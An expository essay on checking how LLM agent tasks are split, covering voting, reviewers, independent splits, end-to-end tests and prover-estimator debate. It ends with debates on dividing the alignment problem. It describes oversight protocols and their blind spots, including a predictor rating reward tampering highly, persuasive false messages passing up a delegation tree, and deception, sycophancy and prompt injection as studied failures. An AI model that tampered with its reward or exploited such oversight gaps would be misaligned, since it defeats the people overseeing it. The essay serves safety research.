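The simplest check is to have several solvers answer the same subtask and accept the answer that wins the vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models that wrote out all the moves themselves could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

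The researchers gave each move to a fresh agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent saw the rules, the previous move, the current position and a short strategy, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answered each step, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If an agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

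pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ),

where k is the lead required. The agents were wrong roughly once in 1,000 steps. With a lead of three, a wrong answer should therefore win about once in a billion steps, and a whole run should fail about one time in a thousand. With a lead of two, about two runs in three would fail. The system made all the moves without an error.

Voting works only if the right answer is reasonably likely and no wrong answer is likelier. If 40% of agents are right and the rest all make the same mistake, the right answer wins 23% of the time when a winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% when it needs a lead of ten. Meyerson and colleagues therefore tried to remove mistakes that agents tend to share. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and badly formatted replies also tended to come from confused agents, so the system discarded both and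 asked again. This barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two agents were both wrong. One step still took 18 votes. Some agents had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and thought that disk 14, at the bottom, was on top.

Voting is practical when each agent makes a single move, because the required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each agent makes several moves, whole sequences have to match, and the computation needed rises exponentially with their length.

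Meyerson and colleagues supplied the split themselves and gave every agent the same strategy. The agent had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved it, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. The researchers did this to test how well agents carry out a plan separately from how well they find one. By supplying the split, they fixed q at 1 in the formula q × pⁿ, and they raised pⁿ almost to 1 for more than a million subtasks.

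The strategy in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, agents given the same instructions could have made all 2,097,151 moves correctly and ended with the whole tower on the second peg instead of the third. More votes would have made this outcome more certain. The error wouldn't be strictly hidden, since each agent sees all the disks and the prompt names the third peg as the goal. An agent that knew the puzzle well could object, but the required format has no place for an objection, and the system would discard a reply that contained one instead of a move.

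Voting can't reveal a hidden error in the split, because every voter on a subtask sees only that subtask. If thirty teams instead of three measured the safety checks that share a blind spot, they would still report that each check misses 10% of bad cases. At most, voting helps indirectly. If the votes on a subtask never settle, its brief may be ambiguous, and the splitter can rewrite it.

Agents can also vote on the split. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, agents proposed ways to break a long multiplication into two simpler problems and combine their answers, and other agents voted for one proposal. As the researchers required more votes, the success rate reached 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. The agents also voted on the answers, so the result doesn't show how much voting on splits contributed. The condition for voting applies to splits too, and it fails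 if most splitters overlook the same thing.

### Reviewing subtasks and plans

In other systems, a reviewer judges each answer before the work continues. *EvoMAS* (2026) describes an evaluator that marks the current subtask as a success, a failure or in need of refinement, with a confidence level and a description of what is missing. After a failure, the planner may retry the same subtask with these notes. If failures repeat or an unexpected constraint appears, it may add, remove or reorder subtasks.

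Reviews like this reveal subtask errors and briefs that no answer could satisfy. They take at least one extra model call per subtask, and they can raise false alarms, as when SheetMind's checking agent rejected correct but unfinished workbooks. They can also miss a wrong split, because the answers may fit their briefs very well. An evaluator would pass the list of subscriptions from the finance workbook because it includes every subscription recorded there, and the planner would have no reason to ask about tools that staff bought on their own cards.

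A reviewer who also has the original request can notice when an answer fits the brief but not the purpose. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do office work, describes verification as checking results against the requirements of the task. The system then repairs a local defect locally, but if a prerequisite has changed, it makes a new plan and checks everything that depends on that prerequisite. However, it identifies what to check from the dependencies recorded in the plan, so if the splitter never recorded that one tool supplies another's data, cancelling the first won't prompt anyone to recheck the second.

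A reviewer can also examine the plan before the work starts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, gives the examples of deleting backups too early and rebuilding indexes before diagnosing the problem. Each step can succeed and still ruin the task, and mistakes become harder to recover from as the work proceeds, so an early review is more useful than a late one. It also takes little effort, because a plan is much shorter than the work. Turkomatic's requesters could review the crowd's plans, and they knew what the job was for. A reviewer who relies on the splitter's account adds much less, as the expert review of the Mars lander showed.

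### Showing solvers the whole problem

*Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a study of how to split problems for language models, includes a prompt that gives each solver the full question, the context so far and its own subtask. With this information, a solver can notice some errors in the split that it would otherwise miss. For example, if a solver counting the people who log in to a tool knows that the company is deciding whether to cancel it, the solver has a reason to mention the programs that also use the tool.

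The solver's only instructions in the prompt are to carry out the subtask and provide the result, so a solver who notices a fault in the split may not mention it. A developer who wants objections should ask for them.

The original question also can't supply facts that nobody has collected. If the three safety teams had known that the combiner would multiply their results, a good team could have pointed out that nobody had tested whether the checks were independent. That would have revealed the gap, but someone would still have had to test the checks together.

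The main drawback of having every solver read the specification is that it uses up attention, and saving attention was one of the reasons for splitting the problem. If a hundred solvers each read a 50,000-token specification, they read five million tokens before any of them starts work.

### Handing a subtask back

Solvers can also report that a subtask is too hard and ask for a different division. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind, which splits a task only when necessary. One model, the executor, attempts the whole task, then reports "task completed" or "task failed". After a failure, a planner divides the task into steps, usually three to five, and each step goes through the same procedure, down to a fixed depth. In a simulated household, for example, the executor may fail to put a clean mug on a desk because it can't find a mug. The planner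 then makes finding a mug a separate step, and if that fails too, divides it into looking on the countertop and looking in the cabinet.

With GPT-3.5, this system completed about 72% of 134 household tasks, compared with 43% for the executor alone and 43% for a plan fixed in advance. On a simulated shopping website, it completed 44% of tasks, compared with 32% for the executor alone and 17% for the fixed plan. The fixed plan did worse there than no plan, which suggests that the timing of a split matters as well as how the problem is split.

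The system divides a task again only when the executor reports a failure. If the planner forgets that the mug has to be clean, the executor can find a dirty mug, put it on the desk, and report success on both subtasks. Prasad and colleagues write that success on the subtasks ensures success overall, which is true only if the split is right. When a subtask does fail, the planner divides it further but doesn't change the plan above it.

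Later systems have more ways to send work back. In *ScopeAct* (2026), the agent that chooses actions on a phone can return BREAK when it can't proceed reliably, and a program interrupts it if the same screen keeps appearing. After a success, though, the agent moves to the next planned subgoal without consulting the model that made the plan. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns control to the level above when a solver fails, is uncertain or needs a review. That level also judges from the actual results whether its own goal has been met. The system completed up to 40 percentage points more tasks than the methods it was compared with, but it also organises the available tools in a new way, so the gain doesn't show how much handing work back helped.

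*ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and revises the plan after every subtask, whether it succeeded or failed. The researchers criticise the 2023 system for running subtasks in separate contexts, which scatters information across the levels. Their model works in one shared context and sees the remaining plan of the level above again each time a subtask ends. Even a success can therefore lead to a new plan, for instance if the solver found the mug in a sink full of dirty dishes. On simulated cooking tasks they report gains of 32% and 29% over earlier methods. They changed both the context and the timing of revisions, so they can't tell how much each change contributed.

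A request for a new split also has to reach the level where the mistake is. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) describes a system that replans only the affected part of a task. In *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026), the coordinating agent can rewrite an instruction or give the subtask to another agent, which saves the work of dividing the whole task again. Both approaches make sense when the fault is local, but they leave a wrong top-level split in place, so an agent that takes over a subtask does the same unsuitable subtask as the first.

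### A second, independent split

A check that takes more work is to have two splitters divide the problem without consulting each other, have solvers work through both versions, and compare the answers. If each splitter is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and wrong splits never give the same wrong answer, then both are right 64% of the time and their answers differ the other 36%. Any answer they agree on is therefore right.

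Splitters with the same training or habits are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose that on 10% of problems both make the same mistake and get the same wrong answer. On the rest, each is wrong independently one time in nine, which keeps each splitter's overall accuracy at 80%. They then agree on about 81% of problems, and about 12% of those shared answers are wrong, compared with 20% of each splitter's answers overall.

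The second splitter helps most by dividing the problem differently from the first. For the three safety checks, the second splitter might divide the work by language and ask each team how many bad cases in its language get past all the checks. The teams would find the languages that none of the checks handles, and their total of about 5% would alert the company because multiplying the checks' miss rates had given 0.1%. If the second splitter had also given each team one check, both calculations would have produced 0.1%.

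Comparing the results of two splits takes roughly twice the work. Mistakes by the solvers also cause disagreements. If each split has 100 subtasks and solvers get 99.9% of them right, at least one version contains a subtask error 18% of the time, even when both splits are right. Voting first is therefore useful, because it removes most of the disagreements unrelated to the split. A disagreement also doesn't show which split is wrong.

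### Comparing assumptions and testing parts together

Engineers can ask for each part's assumptions in writing and check that they are consistent. Mao and colleagues describe each tool available to their agents by its inputs, its outputs, the conditions required to use it, and the changes it makes. The splitter also declares which subtasks need results from which others, and a subtask can't start until those results exist. Similarly, a script could add up the limits in the three memory settings files and report that the total exceeds the machine's memory.

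This check finds contradictions between written statements. It would have caught the Mars lander's error if one document had stated that the legs cause a false sensor signal as they unfold, and the specification had stated that the software relies on the sensors never giving one. It finds nothing when all the parts agree on something false, such as the outdated staff count, or when nobody has declared a dependency. Checking every pair among 100 parts takes 4,950 comparisons, and finding the problem with the memory limits would have required comparing more than two parts at once.

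Some systems learn about dependencies from failed combinations. In *AdaptOrch* (2026), the splitter rates how strongly each subtask depends on others, from none to critical. If the results then fail to combine, the system revises these ratings and reorganises the work. This works only if the combiner can detect the failure, and it can multiply three reports of 10% without any sign of error even if they depend on each other.

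Some errors stay hidden even when the people working on each part pool what they know. Finding them requires collecting new data on the parts together, for example by running one set of bad cases through all three safety checks. This takes little more work than testing the checks separately, but someone has to think to ask for it.

### End-to-end tests

An end-to-end test ignores the split and compares the combined result with the original problem. Mao and colleagues define success this way, requiring the final state of the environment to satisfy the user's request. Such a test can reveal any kind of wrong split, including one that leaves out a part, because it doesn't depend on what the solvers saw.

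An end-to-end test can also need few cases. Suppose someone runs 100 randomly chosen bad cases through the company's whole system. If 0.1% of bad cases got through, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none. If 5% did, about five would get through, and the chance of seeing none would be only 0.6%. But if all the test cases are in English, probably none will get through, and the result will seem to confirm the wrong figure of 0.1%. Testing for rarer failures takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than one bad case in a million gets through, a tester needs about three million bad cases with none getting through.

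A failed end-to-end test shows that something is wrong but not where, so engineers still need the checks on individual parts. The test also has to use the system as it will run in practice, which the test of the Mars lander's legs did not do because the sensors were miswired. Some questions have no practical end-to-end test before the answer matters, such as which transport design will leave a city better off in thirty years.

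### Debate as a check on the split

Debate is a method for questions that nobody can test directly. The opponent gains by finding a flaw, so it has a reason to attack the split as well as the answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes one AI writing a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of that library. A human judge then only has to check which version the live system uses. The flaw is a false assumption about how one part fits the others, and a solver who saw only the function would probably have missed it.

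An opponent in a debate can attack the split only if the rules allow it. Barnes and Christiano had to change their debate rules after dishonest debaters won with claims that were each true but together misleading. Their debates also ran into obfuscated arguments, in which everyone knows that some step is false but nobody can find which one. The 2025 prover-estimator protocol addresses obfuscated arguments by changing what the opponent has to do.

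One AI, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover first states whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the question into a few subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for those, and the prover chooses one subclaim to break down next in the same way. After several rounds a human judges a claim small enough to check. In each round before that, the prover receives

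rᵏ × a × (C − p),

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion, and a is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. To get C, the referee draws answers to the subclaims at random according to the estimator's new probabilities and applies the combining rule. C is 1 if the rule makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the estimator first gave a claim 90% and then gave probabilities for the subclaims that imply only 60%, a prover who has said "too high" gains 0.3 × rᵏ on average. The round number k counts down to zero and r is normally below 1, so later rounds count for more.

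Suppose the prover claims that a large number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. Exactly one range contains a factor, but nobody can find it. The estimator can say, without finding that range, that each has a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. The prover will probably pick a range without the factor, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

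The paper proves that, under three assumptions, training with these payments leads the prover to answer correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a chosen margin. The assumptions are that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, that the human's final judgements count as the truth, and that training settles in a state where the estimator responds almost as well as it can to the prover. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each one.

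The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρδ when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with ten steps that are all necessary has ρ = 10. The theorem allows the assumptions about stability and about the prover's knowledge to each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 1%, that is one question in 25,600.

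If the argument isn't stable, a capable estimator can still defeat a false claim, but a truthful prover may lose, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version instead limits how often each subclaim can be wrong overall. The method also works only with few subclaims at a time, since the bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each one.

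The proof assumes that the combining rule is correct. The prover chooses the subclaims, and the estimator can defeat a prover who chooses them to conceal a false answer, but neither can challenge the rule. If the rule is wrong, the prover can even gain from the error. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1% of bad cases get past three safety checks, and the rule accepts this when the three separate miss rates multiply to less than 1%. An estimator who suspects a shared blind spot gives the claim a 20% probability. The prover says this is too low and presents three true subclaims, each that one check misses 10% of bad cases. If the estimator correctly gives these high probabilities, the claim counts as true under the rule and the prover gains. If it gives them low probabilities, it loses when a human confirms them. Someone could add a subclaim that the checks fail independently, but they would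 first have to think of it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls for a proof that debate reaches nearly the same outputs as the full procedure it is meant to speed up. Such a proof would show that debate is a good shortcut, but not that the full procedure includes all the right questions.

### The checks compared

The table assumes the solvers make no mistakes in their own subtasks. Its entries are judgements based on how each check works, because the experiments described here tested the checks separately and mostly for other purposes. "Yes" means a competent use of the check should reveal the error, and "perhaps" means it depends on who carries out the check and what they know. Some errors of the strong form, such as safety checks that fail together, are not visible to any solver and can be found only with data on the parts taken together or with an end-to-end test.

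| Check | Missing part | Dependency visible when solvers pool their views | Dependency visible in no view | False assumption shared by all parts | Fact lost, or related question answered | Problem too connected for parts of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on subtask answers | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Review of each subtask | no | no | no | no | perhaps | no |
| Review of the plan | perhaps | perhaps | only if it prompts a joint test | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
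| Whole problem shown to solvers | perhaps | perhaps | only if it prompts a joint test | perhaps | yes | perhaps |
| Solvers may hand a subtask back | no | perhaps | no | no | no | perhaps |
| Second, independent split | perhaps | perhaps | only if it tests the parts together | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
| Comparison of written assumptions | no | yes | no | no | perhaps | no |
| Debate with a fixed combining rule | no | no | no | no | no | no |
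| Debate that allows attacks on the split | perhaps | perhaps | only if it prompts a joint test | perhaps | perhaps | perhaps |
| Joint test of the parts on the same cases | no | yes | yes | no | no | perhaps |
| End-to-end test on representative cases | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

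## Whether the alignment problem can be split into independent parts

An end-to-end test can reveal every kind of wrong split, but nobody has a safe end-to-end test of whether a very capable AI system will behave well once people depend on it. Researchers who divide the alignment problem therefore rely heavily on having divided it correctly, and they disagree about whether this is possible.

According to *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, splitting the problem is attractive because the choices a researcher has to search through add up instead of multiplying. Suppose a solution involves six decisions with ten options each. Together they allow a million combinations, but if the decisions form two independent groups of three, a researcher needs to try only 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. Splitting still helps when the groups are partly dependent. If a seventh decision affects both groups, the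 researcher can repeat the search for each of its ten options, which makes 20,000 combinations instead of ten million. But that works only if the researcher knows about the seventh decision. Two teams that each make it separately may find solutions that don't fit together.

### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against plans that rely on splitting the alignment problem, in what he presented as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He mainly criticized the limiting case of iterated amplification, an endless tree of people, or of models imitating people, who each have little time and can delegate to others.

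Wentworth grants that many problems split well. Production lines divide the making of a car, and competitive markets divide the supply of almost everything. He also grants that a hundred people can do whatever one person can, because one of them can do the whole job while the others watch. But factored cognition depends on whether a group can succeed when no member does a large share of the thinking. An alignment plan built on this idea has to divide the problem, then the parts, and so on, so nearly every part must be divisible. The plan fails if even one essential part can't be divided without losing a crucial consideration.

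Suppose the plan produces 1,000 parts that need dividing again, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of having a good division. The chance that all 1,000 have one is then only about 37%. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.99% for each part.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. A splitter who meets an indivisible part can give it to one solver with more time, or go back and divide the problem differently. An indivisible part prevents a solution only if it is also too big for any single solver, which happens less often as AI models become able to work alone for longer. It is more worrying when a splitter wrongly believes that a division is good, because then nobody looks for an alternative.

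Wentworth uses examples from business as evidence that such parts are common. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows what contracts can do, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than the two would together. He has also seen product designers do far better when they could program. In his view, people haven't found a general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries and a strong financial incentive to find one.

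The owner and the lawyer have an easier task than solvers who see only their own part, because they can talk as much as they like. But neither knows which facts the other needs. For example, the owner may not mention that she plans to sell the business in two years, because she doesn't know that a contract can forbid its transfer to a buyer, and the lawyer may not think to ask. This resembles the hidden profiles that psychologists give to groups. The evidence here still comes from experience, not measurement. Matching someone who has both kinds of expertise is also a high standard, and most owners get a contract that serves them well enough.

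An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by explaining things to each other until they understand much of the same material. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customer's requirements were wrong. He thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

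Another participant objected that groups plainly achieve things individuals can't, and that the sale value of start-ups from the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring more than the reverse, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Companies are weak evidence for either side, because they mostly take on work they already know how to divide.

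### Copies that share one goal

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who was himself sceptical of these plans, thought Wentworth was too confident in applying lessons from human organisations. Economists who explain why firms exist, or why markets waste resources, assume that people have different interests. If everyone in the models wanted the same thing, most of the waste would disappear. A tree made of copies of one person comes much closer to that than a company does, and in theory it has unlimited free labour to use for coordination. Dai asked why these advantages wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

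Wentworth answered that people who share goals still face a large information problem. Even if they are honest, they have to work out how much each contribution helped or hurt the result. Economists usually treat this task, called credit assignment, as an incentive problem, because employees exaggerate their own contributions. Wentworth said that the start-ups he had worked in, with about 20 people who mostly weren't trying to claim credit, still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

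Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. The price showed each of them how much a dinner with friends would burden everyone else. It wasn't meant to stop cheating, because the housemates trusted each other completely.

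Dai accepted this but noted that conflicting interests make such prices less accurate, because people have a reason to misstate what something costs them. He also doubted that detailed, laborious work was an obstacle for a tree with free labour.

Wentworth's answer is more relevant to hidden split errors, because these errors depend on what the solvers see and not on their motives. Extra copies help only when they see something new. Dai's argument does apply to many of the errors that a solver could have caught, since copies that share a goal have less reason to stay quiet to protect a schedule or a career.

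### Persuasive errors in a large tree

Wentworth also argued that a tree of well-meaning solvers could select for false messages. Suppose a solver far down the tree ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the solver above passes it on, and so does the next. Messages that reach the top have therefore been selected at each level for seeming worth repeating, whether or not they are true. A larger tree produces more such messages, so it is more likely to produce an extremely persuasive one.

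The effect could be large. If each solver passes on an ordinary mistake half the time, the mistake has about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten levels. A mistake that each solver passes on 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. Such mistakes begin in subtasks, but splitting the problem makes them harder to stop, because a combiner who sees only a short summary may not have the facts to refute them.

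Experiments would limit this kind of selection, because taking a measurement exposes a false claim about it, however persuasive. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments. He also thought copies of himself would do fairly well if they could organise as a society, with small teams working closely together, open forums, and rewards for solving problems. He added that most people probably believe this about copies of themselves, and that most are probably wrong. His objection is therefore mainly to isolated solvers in a fixed hierarchy, and less to delegation in general.

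### Whether small experiments were a fair test

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful than either of them. Besides the shared goal, he pointed out that one model fills every role in the tree, so designers could develop an elaborate procedure for working together and teach it once, whereas a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the plan depended on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people, as Ought had partly done.

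Shah's other reason for optimism was size. If a solver can ask two sub-questions, and training repeats this a hundred times, the result approximates a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ members, or more than 10³⁰, which is far larger than any human organisation. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one would need a specific reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger team does at least slightly better than the one before. Small changes compound over many rounds. If each of a hundred rounds improves the answers by 1% on some measure, the final answers are 2.7 times as good as the first, whereas a 1% decline in each round leaves them only 37% as good.

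Shah had also predicted, before anyone played, that the programming relay would go badly. He guessed that one hard problem would take the relay more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 players. The later results didn't surprise him, and he didn't think they should change his mind about large trees. A similar defence holds that Ought deliberately chose very hard tasks because success on them would have supported an argument for safety, while failure wouldn't show that factored cognition couldn't work. Ought had always expected to need larger trees, automatic splitting, and stored answers that solvers could reuse.

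This is a reasonable defence of the programme, but if small experiments were never a fair test, there is still no evidence that very large trees work, only a prediction that they will. Adding solvers also cannot make up for a question that the splitter left out.

### Outer and inner alignment

The best-known split of the alignment problem has two main parts. Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to score better. The scoring rule is called the training objective. *Outer* alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. *Inner* alignment means getting a model that pursues this objective, and not some other goal that happened to earn good scores in training.

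Suppose developers train a household robot to leave no mess in view of a camera. If the robot learns to push rubbish behind the sofa, where the camera can't see it, the objective was wrong, which is an outer failure. If instead every training home had a blue bin and the robot learned to put things into blue containers, it would fill the bath with rubbish in a home with a blue bathtub. The objective would have penalised this, so this is an inner failure.

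Evan Hubinger, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, set out how the parts should combine. Each arrow below means that if the problems on the left are solved, the one on the right should be solved too:

- inner alignment → objective robustness (the goal that the model's behaviour serves still matches the training objective in new situations);
- outer alignment + objective robustness → intent alignment (the model is trying to do what people want);
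- intent alignment + capability robustness (it stays competent in new situations) → impact alignment (it doesn't do things that people would judge harmful).

People working on outer alignment and people working on inner alignment each take the other part for granted. Hubinger calls an objective outer-aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is trying to do what people want. Those working on outer alignment can therefore ignore what real training produces, while those working on inner alignment take the objective as given and ask only whether the model pursues it. If both succeed completely, the model is trying to do what people want, so the split itself is right.

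Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who redrew the diagram, found that researchers who think mainly about generalisation (how a model behaves in situations unlike its training) use "outer alignment" in a weaker sense. For them, the objective has to be right only in the training situations, and the rest of the problem is to make the model generalise well.

Imagine that a laboratory gives outer alignment to a team that uses the weaker sense and inner alignment to a team that assumes the stronger one. In every training home the camera covers the whole room, so "no mess in view" is exactly what the owners want, and the outer team correctly reports success. The inner team ensures that the robot pursues "no mess in view" everywhere, and also reports success. In a new home with a blind corner, the robot pushes the rubbish into that corner. Both teams followed their instructions, and either set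 of instructions would have worked if the other team had used the same sense of outer alignment. Someone who read both sets would see the gap, so this is the weak form of a hidden split error.

Demski's remedy was to change the second part's requirement, so that the model's behaviour must generalise *acceptably* rather than match the training objective in every new situation. This closes the gap between the definitions, but someone still has to say what counts as acceptable.

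### Whether the split follows natural joints

A split can be logically correct and still be a poor way to divide work. One critic proposed that each part of the alignment problem should concern only one or a few components of the system, such as the training objective, data, architecture or training algorithm, so that separate groups could design them without continually undoing each other's work. Outer alignment would ideally depend on the training objective alone, and inner alignment on the architecture, the model's starting state and the algorithm. The critic thought the usual definitions didn't achieve this. An objective that is harmless when an ordinary model pursues it may be dangerous when a much more capable one does, so the group working on outer alignment can't finish without knowing what the inner alignment group will build.

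Whether a failure counts as outer or inner can also depend on where someone draws the boundary of the system. Suppose developers put a dangerous AI system inside a harmless outer program and call the combination "the AI". The danger now comes from a component that doesn't pursue the purpose of the whole, so an outer failure becomes an inner one, although the system behaves exactly as before. Two teams could each conclude that the same failure belonged to the other.

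*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* raises a more basic objection. The training objective ranks whole systems, because training uses it to choose between them, while a model's own goal ranks the actions open to it. For example, a tournament's scoring rules rank chess programs, while each program has its own rule for ranking moves. It isn't obvious what it would mean for these two kinds of ranking to agree. One could rank each move by how well a program that made it would score, but there may be other reasonable ways to translate between the two. Inner alignment depends on which translation people choose, and neither part of the split includes making that choice.

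Progress on one part can also make the whole system worse while the other part remains unfinished. Consider an AI system with one component that issues rewards and another that learns to predict how much reward each plan will bring. Inner alignment here means accurate predictions. Secretly tampering with the reward component would bring a great deal of reward, so a more accurate predictor rates a plan to do so more highly. The researcher who described this case doesn't want that improvement, although he thinks the distinction between outer and inner alignment is an excellent starting point. Under Hubinger's definitions, the objective was at fault, because a model that performed optimally on it would tamper. But those definitions guarantee alignment only when both parts are completely solved, and real teams mostly produce partial solutions.

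Alex Turner goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*. According to a 2023 notice with the same title from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, he criticises a plan in which developers capture what they want very precisely in a scoring rule, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about optimising it. He argues that each step contains either a serious difficulty that developers could avoid or an assumption they don't need.

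Turner instead treats the scoring rule as a tool for shaping the model, which need not become the model's goal. Parents who praise a child for sharing toys don't want the child to care only about praise. They are happy if the child comes to like sharing for its own sake, even though the child has then failed to adopt the "training objective" of earning praise. Turner holds that human values in general arose this way, as failures to pursue only what the brain's reward circuits reward. On this view, insisting on solving both outer and inner alignment would rule out the only process known to have produced values that people can live with.

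Human development is only one kind of example, and it doesn't reliably produce people with good values. Turner's argument also doesn't show that the split is wrong, since Hubinger says only that solving the parts is enough, not that it is necessary. But it does show how the split could mislead people in the opposite direction from a hidden error, by making alignment look harder than it is. One part can be harder than the whole problem. If a team has to make a model care about nothing but one precise objective, it may correctly report that it can't, and the project may conclude that alignment is impossible when only this route is.

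Some critics would rather divide the problem into cases than into components. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, separates low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can't do irreversible harm, from high-stakes ones, where they can. In a low-stakes setting, developers can notice mistakes and retrain the model as they go. A method that works in one setting works there regardless of what happens in the other, so the parts don't interfere as outer and inner alignment do. The difficulty is then deciding which setting a system is in, because simply running a sufficiently capable system may be high-stakes.

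### Splits that guide research

Demski defended splitting on different grounds, with an example from mathematics. Logical induction is a method, developed mainly by Scott Garrabrant, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant first listed smaller properties that a good method should have. He then invented methods with one of these properties, then methods with several, and finally a method with all of them.

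The finished method, logical induction, has two properties that follow from a single condition. Its probabilities become consistent over time, so that those of a statement and its opposite approach a total of 100%. It also learns sensible odds for statements that are too hard to check in time, such as giving 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7. The condition treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires, roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. The algorithm has no separate components for consistency and for the digits of π.

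The smaller problems were therefore useful even though they weren't parts of the answer. Demski concludes that achieving one alignment property by itself can help, even with a method that doesn't fit with other researchers' methods, because it shows that the property is achievable and may suggest other ways to achieve it. This answers the complaint that outer and inner alignment don't match separate components, as long as researchers use the distinction to find ideas.

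Garrabrant's case gives less support to a project that assigns each property to a different team and plans to join the results. In his case, separate teams would have produced several incompatible algorithms, each meeting its own team's requirements. The split was useful because someone who knew the early methods kept working on the whole problem and was willing to discard those methods.

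## Whether automated alignment research would hide a wrong split

Garrabrant could discard his early methods because he had worked on all of them and still had the whole problem in mind. When AI agents do most of the research, perhaps nobody will be in that position. The worry that such research would hide a wrong split of the alignment problem rests on six premises:

1. Developers will give out alignment research as many subtasks.
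2. A few people or agents will fix the top-level split, and it may be wrong somewhere that matters.
3. Solvers can still do every subtask correctly by its own standard.
4. Solvers will lack the view, the mandate or the reward to question the split.
5. Whoever combines the results won't notice the error.
6. No safe end-to-end test will show the error before people deploy the system.

If all six premises hold, people could deploy a dangerous system while sincerely believing that research had shown it to be safe. The third premise is only that something can happen, but the other five are predictions. Someone who gives each of those five an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should think the whole chain about 33% likely. Mild doubts about every premise therefore still leave a considerable risk, and a good reply has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely.

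### Research done in parts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked less in total than people. These figures cover all kinds of AI research and engineering, not only alignment.

Two studies connected with Anthropic concern alignment itself. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000. The researchers think that thousands of such agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned a team of five agents to each of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a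 user's false beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data). Each agent repeatedly proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score. The agents produced 1,601 methods in all.

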